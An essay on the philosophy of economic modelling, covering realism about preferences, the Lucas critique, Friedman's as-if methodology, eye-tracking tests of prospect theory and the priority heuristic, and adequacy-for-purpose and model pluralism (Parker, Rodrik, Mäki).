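Expected utility theory and prospect theory both assume that the woman who valued a 10% chance of $25 at $4 ranks gambles. If these are the only candidates, the argument supports attributing a ranking to her, but not a probability weight of 0.16, because expected utility theory can fit her answers without one. If rule-based theories are also candidates, even the ranking is in doubt. Dietrich and List could reply that a person looking for an option that is good enough must still have a standard for "good enough" and a belief about which options meet it. This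 may be right, but then almost anything that guides behaviour will count as a preference, and economists usually want to claim much more than that when they write down a utility function.

The exception for "independent reasons to doubt" is a bigger problem than Dietrich and List acknowledge. They suspect that few economists would want to reject their best theories just to avoid mentalism. But given the laboratory evidence against expected utility, even the best available theory may be poor. Physicists also have evidence beyond indispensability, since they have measured the electron's charge in quite different ways and got the same answer. Chemists can similarly cross-check measurements of copper.

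Dietrich and List's advice to collect more kinds of evidence therefore supports realism better than their argument from the best theory does. If the guest's choices, explanations and behaviour in an empty room all point to the same motive, that is some reason to believe the motive is real. If they conflict, the economist has probably ascribed the wrong motive. Mentalism in general would be in doubt if a theory in which nothing played the role of a preference or belief explained all of this evidence better.

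### Dispositions without mechanisms

Francesco Guala, whose view Moscati summarises, thinks of preferences as dispositions that depend on beliefs. They are like the fragility of a glass, which can be fragile even if nobody knows anything about its molecules. Saying that a woman prefers tea to coffee means that she would choose tea in certain circumstances, given what she believes. Her preference has a mainly psychological cause, but a committee or a jellyfish could have preferences produced by quite different mechanisms. The claim that she prefers tea is modest, but it would be false if she chose coffee in those circumstances with those beliefs.

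Some behaviourists have moved towards this middle ground. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts that economists must describe options as the chooser sees them, so that "the last large apple" and "a large apple from a full bowl" may be different options. Thoma would treat the rest of the chooser's psychology as a black box, because economists know little about it. *Causal explanation and revealed preferences* adds that behavioural preferences can still explain choices causally, for example when many different internal mechanisms would produce the same behaviour, so that an economist loses very little by not knowing which one a buyer has.

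### Agents who need not be people

Ross, in *The Economic Agent*, goes further and denies that the agent of economic theory has to be a person. He compares agents with incomes. You can read your salary off a payslip, but your income, as economists define it, is the most you could have spent during the year and still ended it as wealthy as you began. Nobody thinks economists should give up this quantity because it is theoretical. Ross likewise takes an agent to be whatever a utility function describes, which may be a firm, a household, a country or even a group of neurons.

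One of Ross's examples is the "gravity" equation for trade, in which two countries trade more with each other if their economies are large and less if they are far apart. For many years economists used the equation because it worked. Later they derived it from a model in which countries specialise in different goods and trade to their mutual advantage. Ross regards this as a complete economic explanation if the model passes its empirical tests. He treats the countries as the agents, and he thinks the economist does not also need to describe the thoughts of managers and shoppers.

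Ross's view differs from instrumentalism because it relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who thought that some useful patterns are real. We take what he called the intentional stance when we predict a thing's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and goals, as chess players do when they say that a computer is trying to protect its queen. Roughly, the pattern is real if it lets us predict the moves with far less work than following every step of the program. The computer doesn't need to contain anything that resembles a wish to protect its queen. Ross (2025), in *The intentional stance and revealed preference*, still considers this the best defence of the core method of mainstream microeconomics.

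The evidence against such an agent differs from the evidence that would worry Dietrich and List. Ross wants econometric tests that can distinguish between models, usually using aggregate quantities such as prices and trade flows. A laboratory experiment in which students choose inconsistently does not count against such an agent unless the economist has identified the agents with individual students.

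Ross holds that if a utility function changes, we are dealing with a different agent. This is a good reason not to equate agents with people, who remain the same people when they stop liking coffee. But it is also a weakness in his account, because when coffee sales contradict the model, the economist can say that one agent has replaced another. Hans Albert complained about this kind of convenient change of tastes. To avoid it, the economist has to say in advance how long the agent should last and under what conditions.

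Even a real pattern may stop holding when the conditions under which it was observed change. This matters most to people who want to use the pattern to change those conditions.

### Parameters that policy leaves alone

In the early 1970s economists used large fitted models to forecast the economy and to compare government policies. Many of these models included a Phillips curve, a relation in which higher inflation goes with lower unemployment and higher output. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Lucas praised the models' short-term forecasts but argued that these forecasts were no evidence that the models could compare policies. Forecasters often adjusted a constant in an equation when its recent errors had all been in the same direction. This adjustment helps predict next year's economy under the present policy, but not the effects of a new policy.

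His argument, now known as the Lucas critique, is that such equations summarise people's decisions, that the decisions depend on what people expect, and that their expectations depend on policy. In his version of the Phillips curve, sellers can see the price of their own good but not the general level of prices. If a baker can charge more for bread than she expected, either people want more bread, and it is worth baking more, or all prices have risen, and it isn't. She has to guess how much of the surprise is about bread. Averaging over all sellers gives

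output gap = θ × β × (inflation − expected inflation)

The output gap is the percentage by which output exceeds its trend. β measures how strongly sellers respond to a rise that they think is specific to their own good, and θ is the share of a surprise that they put down to such a rise:

θ = variance of relative prices / (variance of relative prices + variance of surprises in the general price level)

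Suppose that β is 0.5, that the variance of relative prices is 4, and that the variance of general surprises is 1. Then θ is 4/5, or 0.8, and the slope is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If everyone expects 2% inflation, an analyst with enough data will find that

output gap = 0.4 × inflation − 0.8

The government concludes that 5% inflation would keep output 1.2% above trend, and adopts it as policy. Once sellers expect 5% inflation, it no longer surprises them, and the output gap is zero. If the government is also erratic, so that the variance of general surprises rises to 16, θ falls to 4/20 and the slope falls too.

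| Policy | Expected inflation | Fitted slope | Fitted constant | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady, low inflation | 2% | 0.4 | −0.8 | 0.5 |
| Steady, higher inflation | 5% | 0.4 | −2.0 | 0.5 |
| Erratic, higher inflation | 5% | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The first equation described a real regularity and would have kept forecasting well if the government had not changed its policy. But to compare policies, the government needed to know β and how sellers form their expectations.

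Lucas calculated that the error could be large. The economists Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated how much a tax credit for investment would increase firms' purchases of equipment, implicitly assuming that firms thought the credit was permanent. Governments often want such a credit to be temporary, so that firms hurry to buy before it ends. With a cost of capital of 14% and depreciation of 15% a year, Lucas found that a credit that came often but never lasted would have about seven times the effect of a permanent one. A credit that was off for five years on average and then on for one would have about 4.5 times the effect.

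An economist who says that a parameter is structural in this sense has to give up the claim if the parameter changes when policy does. In the table, β stays at 0.5 only because the example holds it there. Lucas expected β to be reasonably stable, since it reflects technology, such as how well goods keep in storage, and people's willingness to work more now and less later. But policy could change these too. Firms that have lived through years of erratic prices may build warehouses, which would make it easier to produce more when prices are high. Uneasy Money's *All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique* (2015), a post on an economist's blog, finds it "mind-boggling" that Lucas's followers exempt models built on tastes and technology from his own objection. Keynesian economists replied at the time, as Sergi recounts, that their models' parameters had stayed stable through the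 1970s. More than twenty years after Lucas's paper, Estrella and Fuhrer (1999) wrote that economists had still made relatively little effort to test how much his critique mattered in practice.

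## The view that models only need to work as if true

Lucas wanted parameters that would survive a change of policy, because he wanted to know what people would do in conditions nobody had tried. Many economists ask less of a model. On the as-if view, a theory of choice has to account for the choices people make, but it need not resemble anything in their heads. This view differs from the Platonist reading because the theory can fail. If people regularly choose something other than what the theory predicts, the economist should drop it or restrict its scope.

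### Billiard players, leaves and feathers

Milton Friedman and the statistician Leonard Savage took this view of expected utility theory in 1948. They argued that the theory claims only that people choose as if they had multiplied utilities by probabilities, which hardly anyone does before buying insurance or a lottery ticket. They compared people making such choices to an expert billiard player. We could predict his shots very well by supposing that he estimates every angle exactly, knows the equations of motion and solves them instantly. He does none of this, and if we ask how he picks a shot, he may say that he just figures it out. The predictions are still good because a player whose shots fell far short of those the equations prescribe would not be an expert.

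Friedman extended the argument to the rest of economics in his 1953 essay "The Methodology of Positive Economics". A later book about the essay, also called *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, describes it as the most cited, influential and controversial work on method in twentieth-century economics. Firms take the place of the billiard player. Their owners do not solve equations to find the most profitable output, but Friedman thought that firms that strayed far from it would lose money and close, so the survivors would behave as if their owners had solved them. He gave little weight to surveys in which owners said they set prices some other way, and compared this kind of test to asking people in their eighties how they account for their long lives.

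Both examples rely on selection, since poor players do not become experts and badly run firms fail. No similar process removes people who choose badly between gambles, certainly not within an hour in a laboratory. Berg and Gigerenzer (2010), in *As-if behavioral economics*, also report the economist Chris Starmer's observation that Friedman and Savage rely on a tacit model of mental processes to justify leaving mental processes out of economics.

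If false premises do no harm, then any premise seems acceptable. For example, the premise that a ghost who knows the physics steers the player's cue accounts for the same shots as the equations do.

Friedman thought a theory with unrealistic assumptions was good only if it predicted well and its user knew where it did. The formula for a body falling in a vacuum gives almost exactly the right time for a compact ball dropped from a roof, but a very inaccurate one for a feather. The air pressure is the same in both cases, so we can't decide whether it is "close enough to zero" just by measuring it, and have to test the formula by dropping things. Friedman treated a list of the circumstances in which the formula works as part of the hypothesis.

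This does not rule out the ghost, but another of Friedman's examples might. Leaves grow on a tree roughly as if each one sought as much sunlight as it could get, knew the relevant physics, and could move at once to any vacant spot. Friedman still preferred the ordinary explanation, that leaves grow more densely where there is more sun. He said this was because it belongs to a more general theory that has survived tests on many other phenomena, not because its assumptions were more realistic. The ghost has no such support. But if evidence from other phenomena can support a theory about leaves, it is hard to see why evidence about how owners set prices should count for so little in a theory about firms.

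### Looking under the hood

In *Why Look Under the Hood?*, the philosopher Daniel Hausman (1992) reconstructs the argument he thinks has made Friedman's essay so persuasive. According to this argument, a good hypothesis correctly predicts what it was designed to explain. The only test of a hypothesis is therefore whether it makes those predictions correctly, so nothing else about it matters, including whether its assumptions are true.

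Hausman shows what is wrong with this view by applying it to a used car. A good used car is safe, cheap to run and comfortable, so by the same reasoning the only test would be to drive it, and nothing a mechanic found under the hood could matter. But a test drive covers a few miles, and the buyer cares about the next few years. If we could easily observe everything the car would ever do, there would be no reason to open the hood. Similarly, an economist who already knew all of a theory's future successes and failures could ignore its assumptions, but people use theories mainly when they do not yet know whether the predictions are correct.

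Examining a model's assumptions helps most when the model has failed or someone wants to use it in a new situation. Suppose a billiard player's club fits a slower cloth to the table. If he really solved equations to choose his shots, he would need only the new figure for friction to play as well as before. If he learned his shots through years of practice, he will leave balls short for a week or two. Both accounts fit every shot he played on the old cloth, but only an observer who knows how he learned to play will expect him to play worse at first on the new one.

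Hausman accepts assumptions that are not perfectly true. A car's broken air conditioner hardly matters in Alaska, and a theory of the grain market can safely assume that people buy grain in infinitely small amounts. He also admits that a long record of good performance makes inspection less important. But econometric studies are harder to interpret than test drives, so economists have more reason to inspect a theory's assumptions than car buyers have to look under the hood.

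Simon (1963), in *Problems of Methodology*, doubted that economists had even tested the predictions of Friedman's theory of the firm, which holds that prices and quantities settle where they maximise profits. Simon pointed out that nobody had observed whether they do, because an observer would have as much trouble as the firm in working out the profit-maximising point. We also cannot check whether the maximisers are the firms that survive, because we cannot identify them. Economists did have plenty of evidence about whether owners can do the calculation, and Simon thought the vast weight of it showed they cannot.

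### Who can claim the actual causes

Behavioural economists, who bring psychology into economics, have often rejected the as-if view. Colin Camerer and George Loewenstein wrote in 2004 that economists should ultimately judge a theory by how accurately it identifies "the actual causes of behavior". This realist standard applies to behavioural models too. To meet it, a model would have to be a process model, which describes the steps by which people actually choose.

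Berg and Gigerenzer argue that the best-known behavioural models do not come close to describing how people decide. They call the history of theories of risky choice a "repair program". Scholars once thought that a reasonable person would value a gamble at its average winnings. But the average winnings of the St Petersburg gamble are infinite, and nobody would pay much to play it. Bernoulli therefore replaced money with utility. In the twentieth century the economist Maurice Allais found a pattern of choices that expected utility could not account for, and prospect theory replaced probabilities with weights. Each repair kept the multiplying and adding but used more parameters. Berg and Gigerenzer complain that nobody made a sustained effort to find out how people choose between gambles.

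Berg and Gigerenzer make the same complaint about a model of fairness by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. The model adds two terms to a person's utility, one for being ahead of others and one for being behind, each with its own parameter. When players in the ultimatum game turn down a small offer, the fitted parameters differ from zero, and the economist then attributes the refusal to the players' "social preferences". Berg and Gigerenzer consider this explanation barely more than circular. It would become informative if the same parameters predicted what the players did in other games.

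They also quote the economist Matthew Rabin, who wrote in 1998 that psychology can teach economists about "the true form of the function U(x)". The phrase presupposes that people have such a function and that only its shape is in doubt. This is very close to the Platonist reading, even though Rabin was asking for more psychological realism.

Their criticism applies more strongly to the calculation than to the rest of prospect theory. The idea that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point is a psychological claim that could be true even if nobody ever multiplies a value by a weight.

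### One choice, three procedures

Of the simple rules that Gigerenzer prefers to multiplying and adding, the one that has attracted the most testing is the priority heuristic, which he proposed with Eduard Brandstätter and Ralph Hertwig in 2006. To compare it with the older theories, suppose that the woman from the earlier examples has to choose between two gambles:

A: a 10% chance of $100, otherwise $12

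B: a 90% chance of $25, otherwise nothing

If she follows expected utility theory literally, she imagines each of the four outcomes and gives each a number for how good it would be. She multiplies each number by the outcome's probability, adds the products for each gamble, and chooses the gamble with the higher total.

Cumulative prospect theory, the 1992 version of prospect theory, requires more calculation. She ranks the outcomes in each gamble and works out the chance of getting at least each amount. In A, she has a 10% chance of at least $100 and a 100% chance of at least $12. She then turns these chances into weights. The bent version of her earlier answers gave 0.20 for a 10% chance, and certainty always has a weight of 1. The weight on $100 is therefore 0.20, and the weight on $12 is the difference, 1 − 0.20 = 0.80. Finally, she multiplies the value of each outcome by its weight and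 adds the results.

With the priority heuristic, she first compares the worst outcomes, $12 and nothing. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest possible gain, she takes the gamble with the better worst outcome. The difference here is $12 and a tenth of $100 is $10, so she takes A without considering any probabilities. Had the difference been smaller, she would have compared the chances of the worst outcomes and, if these differed by at least ten percentage points, chosen the gamble with the lower chance. Otherwise, she would have chosen the gamble with the larger prize.

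| Theory | Gamble A | Gamble B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, u(x) = x^0.88 | 0.10 × 57.5 + 0.90 × 8.9 = 13.8 | 0.90 × 17.0 = 15.3 | B |
| Cumulative prospect theory, v(x) = x^0.88 | 0.20 × 57.5 + 0.80 × 8.9 = 18.6 | 0.79 × 17.0 = 13.4 | A |
| Priority heuristic | Worst outcome $12 | Worst outcome $0 | A |

Prospect theory and the heuristic both predict A, so we could not infer from her choice which procedure she used, if she used either. Their predictions differ for some other choices. If the $12 in gamble A falls to $5, the worst outcomes differ by less than $10, and the heuristic predicts B because A has a 90% chance of its worst outcome and B only 10%. Prospect theory still predicts A, which it values at 14.8, against 13.4 for B.

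The heuristic looks much easier to carry out, but the philosopher Ivan Moscati has argued that it is an as-if model too. Its inventors do not expect people to use it when one gamble is plainly better, or when the average winnings of one are at least twice those of the other. The averages here are $20.80 and $22.50, so the heuristic applies. But if the woman has to work this out, she must do the multiplication and addition that the heuristic is meant to avoid. Moscati also doubts that people compare a difference in outcomes with a tenth of the largest prize, and says that introspection gives no sign of it. Some other heuristics are more demanding, such as one for choosing between payments at different dates, which has five parameters and, read literally, needs about as much arithmetic as expected utility.

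Moscati is right that a model does not describe a process just because its inventors call it a rule of thumb, but his reasons are less convincing. Finding a tenth of $100 is not hard, and a person may see that two gambles are roughly comparable without calculating anything. He also objects that people who distort probabilities would first have to know the true probability and then knowingly use a wrong number. But people who have measured the lines in an optical illusion still see one as longer. Similarly, the woman could read "10%" on the ticket and still feel that her chances were better.

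Defenders of prospect theory could say that people do the calculation unconsciously. Moscati replies that this is just a less transparent way of calling the model as-if, because nobody can observe such a process and its only support comes from the choices it predicts. But an unconscious process may also affect where people look and how long they take to decide, so choices need not be the only evidence for it.

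### Watching people choose

Psychologists have used such traces to test both kinds of model. In *Testing process predictions of models of risky choice*, Pachur, Hertwig and colleagues (2013) asked forty students in Berlin to make 24 choices, each between two gambles with similar average winnings. Each amount and probability was hidden in its own box on a computer screen, and the students had to click a box to see its contents. Three of the four researchers had invented the priority heuristic.

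Someone who multiplies and adds should mostly move around within one gamble, for instance from a prize to its probability. Someone who follows the heuristic should more often jump from an item in one gamble to the same item in the other. For problems like the choice between A and B, where the heuristic stops at the worst outcomes, the percentages of moves were:

| Move | Multiplying and adding | Priority heuristic | Random clicking | Students |
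|---|---|---|---|---|
| From an amount to its probability | 57 | 50 | 14 | 36 |
| Other moves within a gamble | 29 | 25 | 29 | 19 |
| To the same item in the other gamble | 14 | 25 | 14 | 24 |

The heuristic came closer for all three kinds of move and in the problems where it takes two or three steps. Across all problems, the heuristic did better than random clicking, which multiplying and adding did not reliably do.

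How often students opened each box gave a different result. In problems of this kind, the heuristic implies that 40% of clicks should go to the worst outcomes and 20% to the best. The students gave about 28% to the worst and about 28% to the best. Multiplying and adding implies 25% for every type of box, which is closer to what the students did, but random clicking also implies 25%. Pachur and colleagues found that the number of clicks depended mainly on how similar the gambles were. In a second experiment, people seemed to rely more on the heuristic when the choice was hard and to make more trade-offs when it was easy.

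These tests also depend on Pachur and colleagues' assumption that everyone first opens each box on the screen once, going through one gamble and then the other. Neither theory of choice implies this, and both did worse when the team instead assumed that people read from left to right. In an earlier mouse-tracing study, the psychologist Eric Johnson and others ran 28 tests of the heuristic's predictions. Eleven came out as predicted, three came out the opposite way and 14 were not significant. Johnson's team concluded that the heuristic fails, but Pachur and colleagues objected that rival theories had not been put through the same tests.

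Eye-tracking needs no clicking, so people can look around the screen as they normally would. Glöckner and Herbold (2011), in *An eye‐tracking study on information processing in risky decisions*, recorded what people looked at, how long they took and what they chose in forty pairs of two-outcome gambles. Cumulative prospect theory predicted the choices well, but the other measures gave no sign that people deliberately calculated weighted sums. All the measures conflicted with the priority heuristic. Glöckner and Herbold preferred models in which people combine amounts and probabilities partly automatically. In one of these, decision field theory, attention wanders between the possible outcomes and support for each gamble builds up until one gamble has enough to be chosen.

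Stewart, Hermens and Matthews (2015) built a statistical model of people's eye movements during simple risky choices and found that the movements hardly varied from one choice to another, or between the start and end of a choice. People made more of the same movements when the gambles were similar, and they gradually looked more at the gamble they would choose. Stewart and colleagues consider these findings inconsistent with prospect theory, the priority heuristic and decision field theory.

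People may also use different methods for different tasks. *Overt Visual Attention* compared models that take a person's sequence of eye movements as input. For simple lotteries, the best model fed prospect theory's values into competing accumulators, which gather support for each option. For complex lotteries, a model in which people compare the options one attribute at a time did better.

Both leading models in *Overt Visual Attention in the Formation of Preference Between Complex Lottery Options* start from where people look, but they differ in how looking affects the choice.

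An experiment that directs people's gaze gives better evidence on that point than one that only records it. *Exploiting the dynamics of gaze to modulate the evaluation of risky prospects* (Le Pelley and Newell, 2026) reports two such experiments, with 217 people in total. Prompts that responded to people's eye movements directed their gaze towards either a sure amount or a gamble, and the researchers adjusted the offers until each person was indifferent between the two. On average, a sure 100 points was worth as much as a 50% chance of 266 points when the prompts directed gaze towards the gamble, and a 50% chance of 283 points when they directed it towards the sure amount.

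An analyst who assumed that value is proportional to points would calculate the weight on a 50% chance as 100/266, or 0.38, in one condition and 100/283, or 0.35, in the other. The difference is small, and Le Pelley and Newell stress that people did weigh up the risks and rewards. But prospect theory's formula has no term for the prompt, so an economist has to look outside it to explain why the weight changed.

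Pachur, Schulte-Mecklenbeck and colleagues (2018), in *Prospect theory reflects selective allocation of attention*, suggest a position between the as-if and process readings. They propose that the theory's parameters reflect how people divide their attention, for example between amounts and probabilities. If so, nobody has to perform the theory's calculation, but a fitted weight still contains information about the person choosing, which a researcher can check by tracking what that person looks at.

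### Explaining with a mechanism that may not exist

An economist who reads prospect theory as an as-if model can accept all these results, since she never claimed that anyone performs the theory's calculations. But she may then have trouble saying what the theory explains. Lehtinen mentions that most methodologists have abandoned instrumentalism partly because economists want to explain as well as predict.

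Moscati suggested in 2021 that the quarrel over preferences was a local case of the old dispute between scientific realists and antirealists. He has since developed an antirealist position, "as-if mentalism", that tries to keep a place for explanation. He holds that people and their minds are real, and that a good theory describes their observable choices correctly, or nearly so, but that utilities, decision weights and heuristics may be fictions. He thinks economists should still use them, because a story about a mechanism helps economists organise what they know, work out what would happen if something changed, and see how to fix a model that fails.

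He limits the claim to decision theory in its present state, and compares it to quantum physics, where several respectable theories also differ about what underlies the same observations. He rejects Dietrich and List's argument from the best theory for the same reason. He also argues, against Mäki, that economists can't build a model to isolate the real mechanism unless they already know roughly what it is. Mäki can reply that a realist can guess at a mechanism and then test the guess. The eye-tracking studies do this, though most of the guesses have done badly so far.

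Realists will say that a false story explains nothing. Moscati is willing to give up the word "explanation" and speak only of stories, but he and the realists still disagree about what the stories can do. Suppose the woman takes gamble A when its worst outcome is $12 and switches to gamble B when A's worst outcome is $5. We could have predicted from the priority heuristic that her choice would depend on the worst outcome, and roughly where she would switch. That is useful even if she never compared anything with a tenth of the largest prize. But her real sensitivity to the worst outcome is what explains the switch. If she would have switched for some unrelated reason, the story explains nothing, even if it fits her choices well.

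Friedman's fiction that leaves seek sunlight gives correct predictions only in some cases. It correctly implies that leaves will be sparser on a side that a wall keeps in shade, because leaf growth does depend on light. But it also assumes that leaves can move instantly to any vacant spot. If a gardener turns a potted tree around in July so that its dense side faces the wall, the fiction wrongly implies that the leaves will have changed sides by the evening.

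## The view that a model is adequate only for a purpose

The fiction that leaves seek sunlight is good enough for a gardener deciding which side of a wall to plant on, but not for one predicting what the leaves will do just after turning a pot around. On the adequacy-for-purpose view, it makes little sense to ask whether the fiction is a good model in general, because its adequacy has to be checked separately for each purpose.

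This view resembles Friedman's, but he judged theories by their predictions, while Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, also counts explaining, teaching and describing as purposes. A purpose can even be to predict something "for roughly the right reasons". A realist can therefore accept the view and set demanding purposes for models.

### The job, the user and the method

When a model's results match observations, scientists often say that the match confirms the model. Parker objects that they usually know some of the model's assumptions to be false, so there is little point in trying to confirm it as a whole. If they treat the match as evidence for the model in general, they may also trust its implications about other matters, where the false assumptions could lead to errors. Parker proposes that they instead test the narrower hypothesis that the model is adequate for a stated purpose.

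The hypothesis can concern a particular use of a model or a type of use. A model is adequate in a particular use if using it achieves the purpose. It is adequate for a type of use if people who use it in that way are very likely to achieve the purpose. Parker's example is a model of storm surges, the rise in sea level that a hurricane causes along a coast. Forecasters want to know whether the water at certain places will pass a dangerous level within 48 hours. If they get one storm right, the model was adequate in that use, even if using it would have given them the wrong answer for most other storms. To show that it is adequate for the type of use, they need evidence that they would get nearly all such storms right using their usual method in their usual conditions.

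A type of use therefore includes the user, the method and the circumstances as well as the target and the goal, so an accurate model can still be inadequate. Its equations may be too complicated for anyone to find the explanation in them. Or a simplification in a forecasting model may magnify the usual errors in the starting data, making its forecasts poor until someone collects better data. Parker accepts that it would be odd to blame the model in such cases. The model is judged inadequate only for that use, and the best remedy may be to change the method.

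The direct way to test a model's adequacy is to try it on a sample of the type of use it is meant for, but often this can't be done. Engineers want to know before a reactor leaks whether their model can simulate how the radioactive material would spread. They can test the model on other materials in other places, but if those places are flat and the reactor stands among hills, success there is only weak evidence that the model is adequate for the reactor.

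One team faced this problem with a model for comparing water policies in the Rhine delta up to 2100. The model had to run fast enough to compare many policies within a five-year programme, and the team could not wait to check its predictions against future floods. They checked, among other things, whether it put past lake levels on the correct side of the point where serious damage begins, and whether raising dikes in the model reduced flood damage by amounts that experts found plausible. They concluded that the model was adequate, but Parker points out that they did not explain why passing these checks was enough.

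Errors that cancel out make testing harder still. A forecast of a shop's revenue may be accurate because it overstates the number of customers and understates what each one spends. Finding the first error then gives no reason to expect bad forecasts, at least until one of the two numbers changes. An evaluator who checks the parts of a model needs some idea of why the model works, or she won't know which errors matter.

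### One estimate, four uses

Consider an economist who applies expected utility theory to flood insurance. She gives a household with wealth x the utility

u(x) = x^(1 − r) / (1 − r)

where r is its degree of risk aversion. (For r = 1, economists use the logarithm of x instead.) From past choices she estimates that r is 2, which makes the utility −1/x. Each household has $100,000 and a 1% chance each year of a flood that would cost it $50,000. Without insurance, its expected utility is

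−(0.99/100,000 + 0.01/50,000) = −0.0000101

A sure $99,010 has the same utility, so the household should pay up to $990 for full cover, although its average loss is $500. The maximum would be $691 if r were 1 and $1,467 if r were 3.

An insurer, a financial adviser, a government economist and a psychologist could all use this estimate, and each would need something different from it.

| Use | What has to be true | Test | What failure would look like |
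|---|---|---|---|
| Predict demand | Households like these buy about as often as the model implies | Forecast sales before a price change, and compare the forecast with a simple one such as last year's sales | The model implies that they all buy at $800, and a third do |
| Advise a client | An r of 2 describes how she wants to trade money against risk once she understands the choice | Show her what 2 implies, and ask again in another form on another day | Her answers give 1 one day and 3 the next, which reverses the advice on a $1,000 premium |
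| Judge welfare | The choices behind the estimate reflect what households want, and not mistakes about the policy | Estimate r again among people who can say correctly what the policy covers | Among them r is 1, so a gain of $290 from cover at $700 becomes a loss of $9 |
| Explain how people think | People weigh each outcome by its probability, or do something equivalent | Track where they look and how long they take | Their eye movements and timing show no sign of weighing |

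The same observation can count against one use of a model but not another. If a client has never bought the insurance that the model recommends, the model has predicted her behaviour badly, but her failure to buy it may be why she needs an adviser. The eye-tracking studies of risky choice already count against the psychologist's use of the model, but they hardly matter to the insurer, who only needs accurate sales forecasts, even if households buy cover because their neighbours did.

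The users also differ in what they can do with the model. An insurer may re-estimate r every month from the latest sales. Edmonds and Gershenson (2013), in *Modelling Complexity for Policy*, call a model "adaptive" if its users keep adjusting it in response to results, and contrast it with one that represents something observed. An adaptive model can work very well without representing anything. But it will probably be too finely tuned to one situation to be of much use in another, and it may give completely wrong answers after a fundamental change. For example, the insurer's r might come to include the effects of advertising. This would not harm the insurer, but an economist who used the same r to judge welfare would mistake those effects for fear of floods.

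Such borrowing is common, because the people who estimate a number are often not the people who use it. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, uses a case from microbiome research to argue that a gap between those who generate data and those who use them can stop adequacy for purpose from being a good standard of evaluation. The team that publishes an r of 2 can't test it for every purpose later readers will have, but it can at least report the choices behind the number and the purpose the team had in mind, and leave the remaining tests to whoever borrows it.

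### Many models for one economy

If adequacy depends on the purpose, economists have little reason to look for a single best model. The economist Dani Rodrik drew this conclusion in his book *Economics Rules* (2015), which describes economics as a collection of models. In *What is dividing economists?* (World Economic Forum, 2015), he compares models to maps. A cyclist needs a different map from someone taking the bus, and neither map is the correct one. He adds that choosing a model is considerably harder than choosing a map.

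Rodrik chooses a model by looking at its critical assumptions, which are those that would substantially change the conclusion if they were made more realistic. The model of a perfectly competitive market, for example, assumes that no firm is large enough to influence the price. An economist can use it to predict that a tax on cigarettes will raise their price even if there are only a few tobacco companies, because the price would rise in either case. But the assumption becomes critical if the government wants to know how a price cap would affect the supply of cigarettes, because that effect depends on the number of companies.

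Rodrik could mean that economists should find the one right model for each case, or that they should combine several. Aydinonat (2018), in *The Diversity of Models as a Means to Better Explanations in Economics*, argues that economists usually combine models and that this improves their explanations. The paper's main example is the American wage gap. Economists wanted to explain why the wages of highly educated workers rose relative to those of less educated workers in the 1980s.

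Economists used a simple model of supply and demand to identify possible reasons for the fall in less educated workers' wages. The number of these workers may have grown faster, employers may have wanted more educated ones, or unions and minimum wages may have weakened. If a growing supply of less educated workers had pushed down their wages, their employment should have risen. It had not, so economists ruled out growing supply as the main cause.

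Trade might have raised the demand for educated workers. In the standard trade model, America exports goods that take skill to make and imports goods that don't, so skilled workers gain in America but not in the countries it trades with. The data did not match this prediction. They agreed better with a different model, in which companies move part of their production abroad and skilled workers can gain in both places. New technology that favours skilled workers seemed to explain the widening wage gap of the 1980s well. But the gap later stabilised while technology kept advancing, so technology could not be the only cause either. Evidence also pointed to the falling real value of the minimum wage and to declining union membership.

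No single model accounts for all this, and economists still lack a complete explanation. But they learned something at each step because each suggested cause also implied something about employment or wages abroad that could turn out to be false. Without such implications, adding models would only have made it easier to fit the wage figures.

In *Second thoughts on economics rules*, Rodrik agrees that the wage gap needs several models. He is less sure about the general principle, because the world is always complicated and economists who keep adding models to match it will end up with an infinite number. He advises using as few as possible.

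### Can anything refute the collection?

Suppose a government caps the price of a medicine. In a competitive market, a cap below the going price makes producers supply less. But a single seller restricts its output to keep the price high. A moderate cap removes its reason to do so, and supply rises. An economist with both models can account for either result. If supply doesn't change, she can add a model in which sellers evade the cap.

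Whatever happens, she will conclude that one of her models was right and that anyone who predicted something else had picked the wrong one. If the models in a collection predict F₁, F₂ and so on up to Fₙ, then the collection as a whole implies only

F₁ or F₂ or … or Fₙ

Each new model with a different prediction weakens this statement, and once the predictions cover every possible outcome, the statement rules out nothing. Rodrik regards the growth of the collection as progress, but a follower of Popper would say that economics loses content as a result.

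Rodrik also does not think that economists should discard a model when it fails, since a model that works badly now "may prove quite useful later". He applies this to the quarrel among macroeconomists after the financial crisis of 2008. Keynesian models had been of little help with the supply shocks of the 1970s, so economists developed models in which people look far ahead and markets work smoothly. After the crisis, when demand was too low, those models were largely irrelevant and the Keynesian ones became useful again. Rodrik is confident that the newer models will also do well again. He may be right, but he does not say when, or what would change his mind.

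On this view, whoever chose the model is to blame when it fails. Rodrik writes that economics is in good shape and that the trouble lies with what economists do with it in public. Mäki (2018), in *Rights and wrongs of economic modelling*, compares this to the slogan that guns don't kill people, people do. He replies that a discipline includes its practices. Rodrik admits that accepted practice does not require economists to think through when their models are useful, and Mäki considers this a flaw in economics. Mäki also notes that someone can always invent a purpose for which a given model is adequate, such as fooling students. He would count only "respectable" purposes, which gives economists a reason to discard some models permanently.

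Rodrik's defence is that a model's critical assumptions indicate where it applies. Economists gather the plausible models, identify each one's critical assumptions, and check these against the case at hand. They can also check whether the model's mechanism is operating and whether its other implications hold. In *Modeling model selection in model pluralism*, Grüne-Yanoff and Marchionni (2018) tried to turn this into a formal procedure for selecting a single model, and found that several of the rules it needed were missing.

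Rodrik wants candidates to be plausible, reasonable and intuitive, but he does not define these words, and on a generous reading far too many models qualify. Which assumptions are critical depends on the question, so an economist who changes her question has to reconsider all the candidates. Some assumptions, such as discrete time, only keep the mathematics manageable. The conclusion may depend on them, but economists usually have no more realistic version to try instead. Checking mechanisms can also favour models that contain very little, because a model that goes straight from the price cap to the new price has no intermediate steps for the evidence to contradict.

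Even if these gaps are filled, there may be too little evidence to choose between the remaining models, or too many comparisons to make. Checking ten candidate models with five critical assumptions each against four pieces of evidence requires 200 comparisons. Rodrik's book has a decision tree with 24 possible distinctions, and Grüne-Yanoff and Marchionni suspect that this is already close to the practical limit. They think that if economists cannot narrow down the candidate models, pluralism about models is not a viable position.

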